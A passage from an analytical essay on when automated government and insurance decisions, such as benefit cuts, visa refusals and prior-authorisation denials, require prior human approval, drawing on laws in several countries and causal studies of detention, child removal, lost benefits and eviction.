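An ordinary housing regulation gives American families with housing vouchers stronger protection. The memorandum does not bind the local housing authorities that run the voucher programme, because they are not federal agencies. But federal regulations require them to offer a hearing before they end a family's assistance for something it did or failed to do. The person who made or approved the decision may not conduct the hearing. This is close to what *Goldberg* required for welfare, and it applies whether a clerk or a computer proposed the termination.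 But if the authority recalculates the family's income and reduces the subsidy, it may hold the hearing afterwards.

### The family's case under each rule

The table assumes that the software would stop the benefit by itself and that each rule covers the body using it.

| Rule | What brings it into force | Must a person decide before the payments stop? | What can the family do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
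| Canadian directive | The system's score | Only at Level III or IV | Use the ordinary appeal, which the department must tell them about |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, unless a law authorises the automated decision | Use the safeguards in that law |
| UK 2025 Act | The same kind of effect, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Usually not | Make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
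| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A listed use | No, though a person must be able to intervene | Ask for an explanation, once the duties apply |
| US memorandum | A principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Only if the agency decides that suitable oversight requires it | Ask for human review and appeal |

Article 22 gives the family the best chance of having a person make the decision beforehand, unless a national law has authorised an automated decision. Under the British Act, a right to contest the decision is enough. In Canada, whether a person must decide depends on a score that is based more on the data than on what the family could lose.

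The assumption about scope leaves out several cases in which no requirement applies. Most Canadian housing benefits come from provinces and cities, which the federal directive doesn't cover. The federal government made a one-off housing payment in 2022 and 2023 through the Canada Revenue Agency, which is also outside the directive. A simple rule like Southampton's automatic suspension could fall outside the Canadian directive because it is a straightforward legal criterion, and outside the AI Act and the American memorandum because it isn't AI. Data protection law covers such rules in principle, but under the ICO's view of simple rules, the British safeguards might not apply either.

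If an official instead reads the file and takes a meaningful part in the decision to stop the benefit, the decision is no longer solely automated. The family then loses its rights under Article 22 or the British Act and must rely on the ordinary benefits appeal. The Canadian directive, the AI Act and the American memorandum still apply, because all three cover software that assists a person. None of these tests measures how likely such an official is to catch mistakes, which has to be determined from evidence.

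### One threshold for many different families

Canada scores systems, the AI Act lists fields, and an American agency classifies uses, rather than individual cases. As with disability benefits in *Mathews*, a test that suits most families can be wrong for a family about to lose its home, and such cases are the reason for requiring a human decision.

The inequality from the discussion of theory, with the same invented figures, can show how large this problem might be. Prior approval avoids 440 in harm per proposed action if a wrongful stop would lead to eviction, and has no benefit if a refund would repair everything. It costs an extra 130 either way. If all families must get the same treatment, approval is worthwhile only if at least about 30% of them would face eviction after a wrongful stop. If only 10% would, the sensible rule is to let the software act, although each family in that 10%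 would gain 310 on balance from an official's decision.

A law can also err by requiring human review when the effects are minor. Article 22 protects anyone who suffers a legal effect, so it can require an official to consider a reduction of a few pounds as well as the loss of a family's entire rent. If officials must spend time approving every small case, they will have less time for cases in which someone could lose their home.

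Canada's questionnaire requires a department to state whether some groups would suffer the most significant negative impacts, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. But the human role depends on the system's level, so naming such a group does not by itself send its members' cases to an official.

System-wide thresholds have practical advantages. A department has to hire and train reviewers before the first case arrives, and outsiders can check a published classification much more easily than thousands of separate judgments about harm. Deciding case by case would also require a prediction of the harm in each case. An official making that prediction would already have started reviewing the case. Software may lack information about the illness or eviction notice that makes the case urgent, and its prediction would be another unchecked automated decision.

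This defence is convincing for facts the agency would have to look for, but much less so for facts it already holds. Southampton, for example, was Mr X's landlord and already knew about his possession order. A rule could set a threshold for the whole system and also send a case to an official whenever the records show rent arrears, a possession order or a dependent child with serious health needs. In the example above, such a check would be worth making if it cost less than 31 per case and reliably found the families at risk.

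## Rules that let software approve but not refuse

An *approve-only rule* lets software grant a request but leaves every refusal to a person. An agency using this rule only needs to know whether the software would approve a request, whereas sending only the riskiest cases to an official requires predicting who would suffer most from a mistake.

New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, lets software accept claims, but only staff can decline them. When a doctor submits a claim for an injured patient, the software scores it. ACC's *How we assess claims* describes the score as the probability that a person would accept the claim, estimated from 12 million earlier ones. The software accepts straightforward claims and passes the rest to staff. According to ACC's *Recording and decision making on injury causes*, the system accepts most claims immediately. An ACC manager quoted by eHealthNews.nz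 said a patient could get a text message within seconds, whereas people used to wait weeks for a letter.

### Why the two errors differ

An insurer that wrongly approves a scan loses the price of the scan, but if it wrongly refuses one, a patient may learn about a tumour months too late. Wrongly refusing a residence permit can keep a couple apart for a year, and they cannot get that time back.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software calculates a 98% chance that a patient qualifies for a $1,000 scan, and that a clinician would charge $40 to check. Even a perfect check would save only $20 on average (0.02 × $1,000), so the insurer should let the software approve the scan. Now suppose the software calculates a 98% chance that another patient does not qualify, and that a wrongful refusal would do harm valued at $20,000. The average harm from refusing is $400, so a clinician should check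 the refusal if the check would catch more than one in ten wrongful refusals.

Wrongful approvals are hard to notice under this rule because people seldom complain about getting something they were not entitled to, so an agency has to look for them itself. ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check* tells staff to confirm that the software decided correctly on the data entered when the claim was registered. That check would catch errors from a faulty model, but it would not detect a false statement on the form.

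ACC's score also predicts what its staff would have decided, even if that decision would have been wrong. ACC's *Claims approval privacy impact assessment* says the insurer set its thresholds to give results similar to manual approval. If assessors had been too strict with back injury claims, for example, the software would give those claims low scores and send them to the same assessors. An approve-only rule can therefore speed up good decisions without making refusals fairer.

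### What American insurance laws require

American health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they may not pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their agreement first. They usually ask whether the treatment is medically necessary. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey by insurance regulators in which 68% of companies selling individual major medical cover said they were using or exploring AI to approve such requests. Only 12% said the same for denials. By their own account, many insurers therefore already seemed to follow something like an approve-only rule.

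Colorado and Washington have written the rule into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals", but a denial based on medical necessity needs "human review and approval" by a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June, lets algorithms "process and approve" requests but requires human review before they are used to deny care as medically unnecessary.

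The two laws differ in what the clinician must review. In Washington, she must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Colorado instead requires the software to consider the patient's history. The clinician must review and approve the denial, and someone must review the terms of the plan. She seems to comply if she reads the software's proposed denial, finds it plausible and signs. A court might require more, because the bill's opening declaration, unlike its operative text, refers to professional judgment and "meaningful human oversight".

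The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is stricter about the software, which "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A professional must decide, after considering the same kinds of information as in Washington. The bill is less clear about automated approvals. Read literally, it lets only a professional determine medical necessity, which includes finding that a scan is necessary. But elsewhere it lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests and reserves only denials and changes for clinicians, so software can probably approve them too.

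As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* only barred insurers' reviewers from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" of a denial. A committee's 2025 version barred them from using software in any way to suggest, recommend or assist in a denial, and required a licensed clinician to make every denial. The final act dropped both provisions and instead forbids reviewers to use an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

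Texas lawmakers probably meant to allow a reviewer to sign a denial that software recommended, because they removed wording that plainly banned such recommendations. One could still argue that the software partly made the decision, especially as the act defines automated systems to include those that only recommend. The Kansas researchers summarise the act as permitting AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, but this overstates the restriction, because the act prohibits automated denials and not approvals.

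Other states regulate how the clinician reaches a decision. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) reports that in Arizona a medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Utah's new law also requires a judgment that AI has not dictated.

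| State | Requirement for a denial based on medical necessity | Could a clinician merely sign what software proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis | Possibly, if her signature counts as a further basis |
| Colorado | A clinician reviews and approves the denial | Probably |
| Texas | Software may not make it "wholly or partly" | Unclear |
| California and Washington | A clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances | No, though she may agree after reading the file |
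| Arizona and Utah | A clinician exercises independent medical judgment | No |

The stricter wordings are still hard to enforce, because a signature looks the same whether the reviewer read for twenty minutes or two seconds. California at least requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Silverboard and colleagues note that Washington insurers must report how many requests they denied with the help of AI. A regulator would learn more from how often clinicians overruled the software.

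These laws also leave some refusals to software. The Texas ban covers findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. It does not cover refusals because a form is incomplete or the plan excludes the treatment, though the patient still goes without care. The laws differ on partial refusals. If a doctor asks for twenty sessions of physiotherapy and software approves ten, California and Washington treat that as modifying care, but Colorado's clause refers only to a "denial of coverage".

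Some lawmakers have taken the same approach where the loss is clearly financial. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) describes an Illinois law on *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays a doctor for a cheaper service than the one billed. From 2028, a person must make or review every downcoding decision, even though an insurer could correct a mistake by paying the difference. Irreversible harm may explain why legislators worry about refused treatment, but it isn't their only reason for wanting a person involved.

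### Canadian visas and residence permits

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, also applies an approve-only rule. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) states that none of the department's systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer. The Manitoban's *AI use in immigration processing* reports that IRCC's automated systems have assessed more than seven million applications. The department began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to all other countries in 2022.

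For most kinds of application, the software doesn't give final approval either. It can find that an applicant is *eligible*, meaning that she meets the conditions for the visa. An officer then assesses whether she is *admissible*, which includes security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two exceptions, the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary measure for people coming from Ukraine.

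The ban on automated refusals seems to be the department's own policy. Canada's immigration law allows automated systems to make decisions, and the department rated its visitor visa system at Level II, where the federal directive would let software decide alone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the department had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software could only approve. That reasoning assumes that nothing bad happens to applicants the software doesn't approve.

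### Waiting for an officer

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) tested part of that assumption. In April 2021 the department introduced a tool for people in Canada applying to stay with a spouse or partner. Applicants the tool found eligible waited an average of 7.7 months for a final decision, and those it sent to officers waited 9.5 months. Nearly all Haitian applicants went to officers, and they waited twice as long. Applicants from India and South Korea passed automatically more often and waited less than average.

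The department had intended to give the second group the staff time it saved, so that both groups would wait about equally long. It never checked whether the tool had cut waiting times for everyone. It knew that applicants sent to officers were falling behind, but had no plan to narrow the gap.

The difference of 1.8 months does not measure the harm the tool did. The auditors accept that files sent to officers may be more complex and so would have taken longer anyway. The figure could also understate the harm, because averages for finished applications omit everyone still waiting. In this programme the average age of backlogged applications rose from 27 to 47 months during 2022, as staff finished newer files ahead of older ones. Nobody has separated the tool's effect from that of the department's other problems. The audit was about speed, so it cannot show whether officers refused the right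 people.

Annual admission targets made the problem worse because officers finalise a fixed number of applications each year. When software speeds up a simple file, that file can take a place that an older one would otherwise have had, so an automated approval can harm other applicants. The tool would help both groups of applicants only if the department raised the target or reserved enough places for the slower files.

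Das and colleagues also examined what applicants wrote on Reddit. One woman, whose family had already been refused visas once, applied again for her parents after learning she was pregnant. She was due in November and needed their support, but worried that another refusal could hurt their chances later. A visa granted the following spring would not have made up for missing their help in November. Such posts show what applicants can lose but not how often they lose it, since people with trouble-free applications have less reason to post, and applicants seldom know whether software sorted their file.

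Without a deadline, an agency can comply with an approve-only rule by refusing nobody and leaving the difficult files unopened. A rule can limit this delay by also setting a deadline for the person who decides. Washington gives insurers three days to answer an ordinary electronic request and one day for an urgent one, once they have the necessary information. A request is urgent if, among other things, delay could seriously jeopardise the patient's life or ability "to regain maximum function".

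### Officers who read a referral as a warning

Some officers may also treat a file less favourably because the software did not approve it. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes a 2017 pilot that sorted Chinese visitor visa applications by risk. The software approved the lowest-risk tier and referred medium- and high-risk applications to officers, who therefore had good reason to see a referral as a warning.

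The department now keeps the system's analysis from officers and teaches them that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse. This should help, but officers can still draw conclusions from the files they receive. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 850 qualify. If software approves 500 of those who qualify, officers get the other 500 applications, of which 150 should be refused, so the share that should be refused doubles from 15% to 30%. An officer who notices this increase may become too suspicious of the remaining 350 applicants who qualify.

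Hiding the software's reasoning cannot prevent this, because an officer who is asked to assess eligibility can infer that the software did not approve it. The department could randomly send officers some files that the software would have approved, without marking them. Officers could then no longer assume that every file had failed a test, and the department could learn from their decisions how often the software approves people it shouldn't. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives another reason not to assume that a referred file is weak, since officers still approve most of the applications to extend a visit that the software passes to them.

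There is little direct evidence of how much referrals influence officers. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse files flagged as high risk. She cites internal figures suggesting that they spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. But in thousands of cases, she has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times. That could mean that flags rarely matter, or that officers rarely record them. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, points out that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them. They can ask a court to review a refusal, but that doesn't help those still waiting for a decision.

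### When granting is the dangerous act

An approve-only rule gives poor protection when granting a request could lead to someone being hurt. If software wrongly grants a gun licence, the licensing office can revoke it the next day, but by then the holder may have shot somebody. Reserving refusals for an official would spare the applicant inconvenience without protecting the potential victim. Canada avoids this problem for most visas because software may find that a visitor has enough money for the trip, but an officer still checks whether she is a security risk.

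When software handles medical prescriptions, its approvals also need checking. Silverboard and colleagues describe a pilot in Utah that lets software renew certain routine prescriptions on its own for patients with chronic conditions. The state is using such trials to find out how well the software performs and whether it needs more safeguards before wider use. A cautious trial can start with a physician approving every prescription, then move to reviewing prescriptions afterward as experience accumulates.

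Checking the first 100 patients' prescriptions can reveal common mistakes, but probably not rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one prescription in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. Limiting the software to treatments whose side effects show early and usually pass may be a stronger safeguard. A patient whose acne cream makes her face red and sore can usually stop using it, so reviewing her prescription later can still protect her. Moving to later review would be much harder to defend for a drug whose first dose could cause permanent injury.

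Health insurance differs from prescription renewal because approval only means the insurer will pay. A doctor has already examined the patient and recommended the treatment, and must normally decide again before giving it. Software that approves an unnecessary operation can contribute to a serious injury, but it isn't the last check. When software renews a prescription by itself, no doctor has to approve the renewal before the patient gets the medicine.

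Approving or refusing a prescription renewal can be dangerous. If software wrongly renews a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys, she may permanently lose kidney function. If it wrongly refuses to renew her heart medicine, she may have a heart attack before a doctor reads the file. A rule that requires a doctor's decision only for refusals, or only for approvals, would miss one of these harms. Where a few more doses are safe, the software could issue a short supply until a doctor decides.

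Lawmakers should therefore decide whether to reserve approvals or refusals for a person by asking what harm each would do if it were wrong, and whether anyone could repair that harm. For a scan or a spouse's residence permit, the rule must mainly guard against wrongful refusal. The rule for a gun licence or a risky new drug must guard against wrongful approval, even though the applicant asked for it.

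## Studies of lasting effects from detention, child removal and lost benefits

Close to a fifth of American prisoners were once in foster care, as Baron and Gross (2022) note in *Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?*. Foster care may not be the cause, because authorities mostly remove children from homes where something has already gone badly wrong, and those children might have got into trouble anyway. Comparing detained defendants with released ones, or evicted tenants with those who kept their homes, has the same weakness. To find out whether a decision caused a lasting loss, researchers need to compare people who were alike beforehand but whom officials treated differently.

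### Strict and lenient officials

Many child protection offices give each new case to whichever investigator is next on a list. Some investigators recommend removal more readily than others, so chance partly determines which children leave home. Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, explains what researchers can learn from this by ranking cases from mild to severe. A strict investigator starts removing children at a lower severity than a lenient one, but both leave the mildest cases at home and remove the most severe. Their decisions differ only for children between the two thresholds, so comparing outcomes across investigators measures the effect of removal only for those children.

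Suppose, with invented figures, that strict investigators remove 30 children in every 100 and lenient ones remove 20. Police later arrest 16 of the strict investigators' 100 children and 14 of the lenient investigators'. If chance made the two groups alike, the two extra arrests come from the ten extra removals, so removal raised a borderline child's chance of arrest by 20 percentage points. In general,

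effect of removal = (difference in outcomes) ÷ (difference in removal rates).

The division magnifies chance variation. One more arrest in the lenient group would have halved the estimate.

The method also fails if officials affect children in ways other than the removal decision. For example, an investigator who removes many children may also call the police more often or send more parents to drug treatment. The method further assumes that strict investigators generally remove the children that lenient ones would have removed, plus some others.

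Borderline cases are useful for judging prior approval because an approver changes the outcome only when she refuses what software proposes. If every official would agree with the proposal, asking one of them adds only cost and delay. But some decisions are plain mistakes rather than borderline cases. Any competent assessor who had read the note on Mr X's file, for example, would have left his housing benefit alone. A child who is obviously safe at home probably loses more from removal than a borderline child does, but these studies can't measure how much more because hardly any investigator removes such children on purpose.

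### Detention before trial

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, applied the method to American bail judges. They found that detention makes conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. The version published in 2018 compares defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County who were released within three days of their bail hearing with those who were not. For a borderline defendant, release lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points and of pleading guilty by about 11. It raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points, although in 2016 they had described their evidence on employment as only suggestive.

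The researchers think that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea bargaining. Someone in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home at once if he pleads guilty, but could wait weeks in a cell if he contests the charge. Employers may turn him down because of the conviction. If a judge later decides that he should never have been in jail, releasing him does not withdraw the plea. Some of these defendants had committed the offence, so the extra convictions are not all wrongful, but the outcome depended partly on which bail judge they happened to get.

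The lasting harm therefore arises when the defendant pleads, which may be within days or months. Many of those who missed the cutoff stayed in jail much longer than three days, so the three-day comparison doesn't show that three days are enough to cause this harm.

Dobbie and colleagues also found that detained defendants committed fewer crimes before trial and missed fewer court dates, with no detectable effect on future crime overall. But in a 2017 study of people facing minor charges in Harris County, Texas, Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson found that detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than similar people who had been released, and faced more new charges over the following eighteen months.

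A 2022 study of young people in Michigan, by Jason Baron, Brian Jacob and Joseph Ryan, suggests that even short stays in juvenile detention can have lasting effects. The median stay in the state's detention centres is about two weeks. The researchers estimated that detention made a young person 31% less likely to finish high school and 25% more likely to be arrested as an adult. They matched detained youths with similar ones who were not detained but did not use random assignment, so unrecorded differences between the groups could explain part of these estimates.

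### Child removal in Illinois, Michigan and Sweden

Researchers disagree much more about child removal. The table shows the estimated effect on borderline children in three places.

| | Illinois | Michigan | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Doyle | Baron and Gross | Helénsdotter |
| Cases | Investigations, 1990–2003 | Investigations, 2008–2016 | Court cases, 2001–2019 |
| Official assigned by chance | Investigator | Investigator | Judge |
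| Share removed | About 20% of those investigated | About 2% of those investigated | 89% of those brought to court |
| Effect of removal | Adult arrests up 39 points | Arrests by age 19 down 25 points | Deaths by the year of the 19th birthday up 6.8 points |

Doyle's 2007 study followed Illinois children who were between 5 and 15 when the investigation began and whose families received welfare. Children in borderline cases had better outcomes in juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment when they stayed at home, especially if they were older. Doyle urged caution because the estimates were very large and imprecise. In *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (2008), he found that removal made children in borderline cases two to three times more likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults.

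Baron and Gross used the same design on 118,273 investigations in Michigan and found the opposite. Among borderline children who stayed at home, 37% were arrested by age 19 and 35% were convicted. Removal cut these rates by 25 and 28 percentage points respectively. A simple comparison would have been misleading, since removed children were 4 points more likely to be arrested than other investigated children with similar records. The 25-point estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to one of about 50 points. In an earlier Michigan study, *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2021), Gross and Baron reported that removal halved later allegations of abuse or neglect and improved school attendance and maths scores.

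The Swedish study, *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025), has a cleaner design. It covers cases in which a local authority asked a court to remove a child without the family's full consent. The courts assign judges in rotation. A judge sees the family for about an hour, if at all, and decides only whether to remove the child, so the judge has few other ways to affect the child's life. Judges near the strict end approve 95% of removals, and those near the lenient end approve 81%.

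About 1.8% of children in borderline cases who stayed at home died by the year they turned 19, and Helénsdotter estimates that removal added 6.8 percentage points to this. Suicides in care account for most of the increase. The estimate relies on only 80 deaths among some 11,000 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 13.4 points. She observed more directly that raising the chance of removal from 78% to 93% raised the chance of death by 1 point. The 6.8-point estimate scales this up to the difference between certain removal and no removal.

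In her simulation, a study of this size had about a 30% chance of detecting such an effect. Studies with so little power tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, so the evidence that removal increased deaths is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. Her central estimate implies that removal caused 22 extra deaths among the borderline children, and the lower end of the interval implies five.

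### Why the answers differ

In 1998 the median stay in foster care was 36 months in Illinois and 13 in Michigan, and 45% of Illinois foster children had lived in three or more homes, compared with 24% in Michigan. Baron and Gross think the difference between the two foster care systems most likely explains the conflicting results. In Michigan, about half of the borderline children left care within a year, and of those who had left by the end of the study, 83% had returned to their parents. The children's safety and schooling improved only after most of them were home. The researchers infer that the parents had changed in the meantime, helped by social workers and motivated by the prospect of getting their children back. Offering services without removing the child made little difference.

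But length of stay can't explain the Swedish deaths. The average stay there was 25 months, between the two American figures, and the rise in suicides was already statistically detectable nine months after the court's decision. Many of Michigan's borderline children would also still have been in care at that point.

The quality of care better explains the deaths. Helénsdotter obtained case notes and investigations for 56 of the removed children who died of unnatural causes. Poor care contributed to 55% of these deaths, most often through inadequate psychiatric treatment. A child who moves out of their clinic's area has to join a new waiting list, and most children wait more than 60 days for a first treatment. Violence or bad influence from other young people in the same home contributed to at least a fifth of the deaths. In the best quarter of local authorities, removal had almost no effect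 on suicides and overdoses.

Half of the Swedish children spent some of their first six months in a group home or institution, and relatives in Sweden seldom take in foster children. In Michigan, 55% of borderline children went to relatives first and only 12% to group homes. This difference is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because removal raised deaths about as much among Swedish children who were likely to go to foster families. A review by Matthew Lindquist, summarised in Stockholm University's *New Report*, also favours foster families over institutions and finds that early help for families at home works best.

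The effect of removal also depends on what the child would have had at home. Swedish families get free or cheap health care and extensive support whether or not the authorities remove a child. In Michigan, a child who enters care becomes eligible for health coverage and other services. The same foster home could therefore leave an American child better off and a Swedish child worse off.

The borderline children in the two states may also have differed. Illinois removed a far larger share of the children it investigated, so its borderline cases may have been milder. The gains in Michigan were largest among children who were probably in the most danger. But investigation rates vary between states, and both states removed about 3 in every 1,000 children overall, so it remains uncertain whether their borderline cases differed.

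Age explains some of the conflict. Michigan's reduction in convictions came mainly from children aged 6 to 11, and the estimate for those aged 12 to 16 was small and not statistically significant. Doyle found more harm among older children. The Swedish children in the mortality estimate were 14 on average, and many were in court because of their own behaviour. Still, even the most pessimistic reading of the estimate for the older Michigan group is well below the 41-point rise in convictions in Illinois.

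Helénsdotter also measured crime. Among borderline children aged 15 or over, removal sharply increased offences other than drug crimes within a year, and most of these took place in care. This makes it unlikely that the studies disagree only because they measured different outcomes, with removal preventing crime but still leading to suicides.

On this evidence, an approver who refused every borderline removal would have protected children in Illinois and Sweden but harmed them in Michigan. An approver needs to know where the child would live and whether the child's treatment would continue, because knowing that a childhood is irreplaceable does not help her choose. The papers Swedish judges receive rarely include anything about the intended foster family. In 80% of cases, the local authority has already taken the child into emergency care by the time the judges see the case, and the judges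 almost never end that care before ruling on the petition.

### From a lost benefit to a lost home

The case for requiring human approval before an automated system cuts benefits depends on the claim that a wrongly stopped payment can lead to unpaid rent, then eviction, then lost health or work. No study has followed the same people through all of these steps.

In November 2006 Indiana's governor announced a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM to replace visits to county welfare offices with online forms, faxed documents and call centres, The Nation reported. The system reached two-thirds of the counties, so the others could be used for comparison. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records of nearly 3 million recipients and found that after a year enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash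 assistance and 4% in Medicaid.

Some of the people who dropped out may no longer have qualified, so these percentages are not error rates. But Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* reports that the system did not tolerate mistakes on forms, made people resubmit all their documents, and kept callers waiting a long time. The people it removed at renewal tended to be needier, while those it kept from enrolling tended to be less needy. A rule that protected only existing recipients would therefore have covered the group with more to lose. An official who had to approve each termination could have checked whether a missing document was already in the old file, if she still had access to the file and time to look.

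Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, studied what happens to people after they lose Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled people with little money. A 1996 law required a new medical review for nearly all recipients who turned 18 after 22 August that year, while most who turned 18 earlier moved to the adult benefit without one. People born a few weeks apart should otherwise be alike, so the cutoff works much like assigning a judge at random. NBER's *The Impacts of Disability Benefits on Employment and Crime* reports that about 36% of those reviewed lost the benefit, which left them nearly $10,000 a year worse off than those who kept it.

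Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found that in the two decades after people lost SSI, the loss increased their criminal charges by 20% and their chance of being in prison or jail in a given year by 60%. The extra charges were mostly for crimes that bring in money. According to LSE (2022), men faced more charges for theft, burglary and drug dealing, and women for theft, fraud and prostitution, but violent crime hardly rose. The resulting enforcement and imprisonment cost taxpayers nearly as much as the government saved on benefits.

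These young people lost their benefit lawfully, and many lost it for good. A wrongful cut that lasts a month would presumably do much less harm. Still, the study shows that losing a basic income can cause harm that later payment would not undo, such as a criminal record.

*Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) examines tenants in New York City and in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Tenants' earnings were already falling and their hospital visits rising before they reached court, so comparing them with other tenants would overstate the harm of eviction. The researchers instead compared tenants whose cases were assigned by chance to strict or lenient judges. They found that an eviction order increases homelessness and hospital visits. According to a summary by the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, it also reduces earnings and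 access to credit for about two years.

| Link in the chain | Basis | People in the study |
|---|---|---|
| A badly run automated system ends benefits | Measured | Benefit recipients in Indiana |
| Losing the benefit leaves the rent unpaid | Inferred | None |
| Unpaid rent leads to an eviction order | Inferred | None |
| An eviction order leads to homelessness, illness and lower earnings | Measured | Tenants already in court in two American cities |
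| Losing a benefit leads to crime and imprisonment | Measured | Disabled people turning 18 in 1996 and after |

The cases of Mr X and George Eldridge show that losing a benefit can put a home at risk, but nobody has measured how often it does. If the estimate for each of the two inferred links could be as low as half or as high as double the true share, the combined estimate could be anywhere from a quarter of the true figure to four times it. Multiplying the measured effects would add further error, because a disabled 18-year-old living with his parents and a tenant facing eviction in Chicago may react very differently to losing the same amount.

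### Would paying the money back later have helped?

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Mathews* depended partly on back payment being a good enough remedy for most disabled workers. None of these studies tested this directly by varying when people got their money back, but some of their results are relevant.

In the SSI study, the gap in benefit receipt between the two groups narrowed over the years, but the gap in criminal charges lasted for more than two decades. Bringing current benefit income closer together isn't quite the same as repaying arrears, since a lump sum might have paid off debts or covered a deposit on a flat. But a lump sum could not have erased convictions, and one paid after ten years would have come too late to prevent the first theft.

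Much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment remained after Indiana scrapped IBM's system, so some people evidently did not return to the programme. Back payment would miss anyone who had stopped asking for benefits, unless the state looked for them.

Collinson and colleagues compared tenants who received an eviction order with tenants who were also in court but did not receive one, so their result measures the added effect of the order. In many cases, paying off the arrears before the ruling could have prevented that added harm, but it would not have undone the earlier stress or missed meals. The same payment made a month after the order might have done little except reduce the tenant's debts.

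### Which effects last, and for whom

The evidence of a lasting effect is clearest for detention, at least for borderline defendants. For every 100 such defendants judges detain, about 14 are convicted who otherwise would not have been, and the effect on employment is still visible years later. A check on detention needs to happen before the defendant pleads guilty, because an appeal that takes two months may be useless to someone who pleaded guilty in the second week.

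Removal can have even more serious effects, and whether they are good or bad depends on the child's age and the care available. It is therefore unsafe to assume that leaving a child at home is a harmless default while someone reviews the case. Swedish authorities must reassess each placement every six months, but hospital admissions for mental illness rose within the first month after the court's decision. If any hospital admission of a child in care triggered a review, that review would often happen months before the scheduled one, which could come after the child had died.

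For benefit cuts, the evidence supports giving the most protection to people who live on the payment and have nothing to replace it. The SSI recipients lost a large income at an age when few had savings or work experience, so their losses can't be used to estimate how a short interruption would affect a pensioner with savings. An agency could sort cases by how much of a person's income the benefit provides and how soon their rent is due.

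## What compensation does for people wrongly imprisoned

Prison causes losses that remain after release, and the law often offers money for them. If the money restored most of what an innocent prisoner had lost, an authority could make a reasonable case for relying on later review. That case depends on how many wrongly imprisoned people receive anything, how much they get and when, and what the money changes in their lives.

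### Who gets paid

Brian Buckle spent five years and four months in a British prison for sexual offences before his appeal succeeded in September 2022. At a retrial, the jury acquitted him in just over an hour. According to The Justice Gap's *MPs speak out against ‘cruel’ and ‘inhuman’ miscarriage of justice compensation scheme*, the Ministry of Justice still refused him compensation. To qualify, he needed a new fact showing beyond reasonable doubt that he had not committed the offences, and the acquittal did not meet that test because it meant only that the jury was not sure he had.

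Parliament introduced this test in 2014. Before then, about 46% of applicants received compensation, but in the six years to April 2024 only 39 of 591 did, or 6.6%. The minister, Alex Davies-Jones, replied that many applicants did not fall within the scheme and that only 133 had passed an initial check, which would make the success rate 29%. Neither figure measures the share of innocent applicants who received money, because the test also rejects innocent people who have no new evidence.

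The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that the test did not breach the presumption of innocence, though five of its 17 judges dissented. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has provisionally proposed that people should qualify if they can show they are more likely than not innocent. That standard would be easier for someone like Mr Buckle to meet, but the burden of proof would still be on him.

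In the United States, an *exoneree*, a person convicted of a crime and later officially cleared, can seek compensation under a state compensation law, through a lawsuit, or through a special bill in the legislature. Mandery, Shlosberg and colleagues (2013), in *Compensation Statutes and Post-exoneration Offending*, counted 27 states with compensation laws, and by 2025 nearly 40 states had one. Lawsuits are hard to win because the exoneree must usually show that officials violated a specific right, and a witness's honest mistake doesn't meet that requirement. Mandery and colleagues cite a 2008 finding that only 41% of wrongfully convicted people ever received any compensation.

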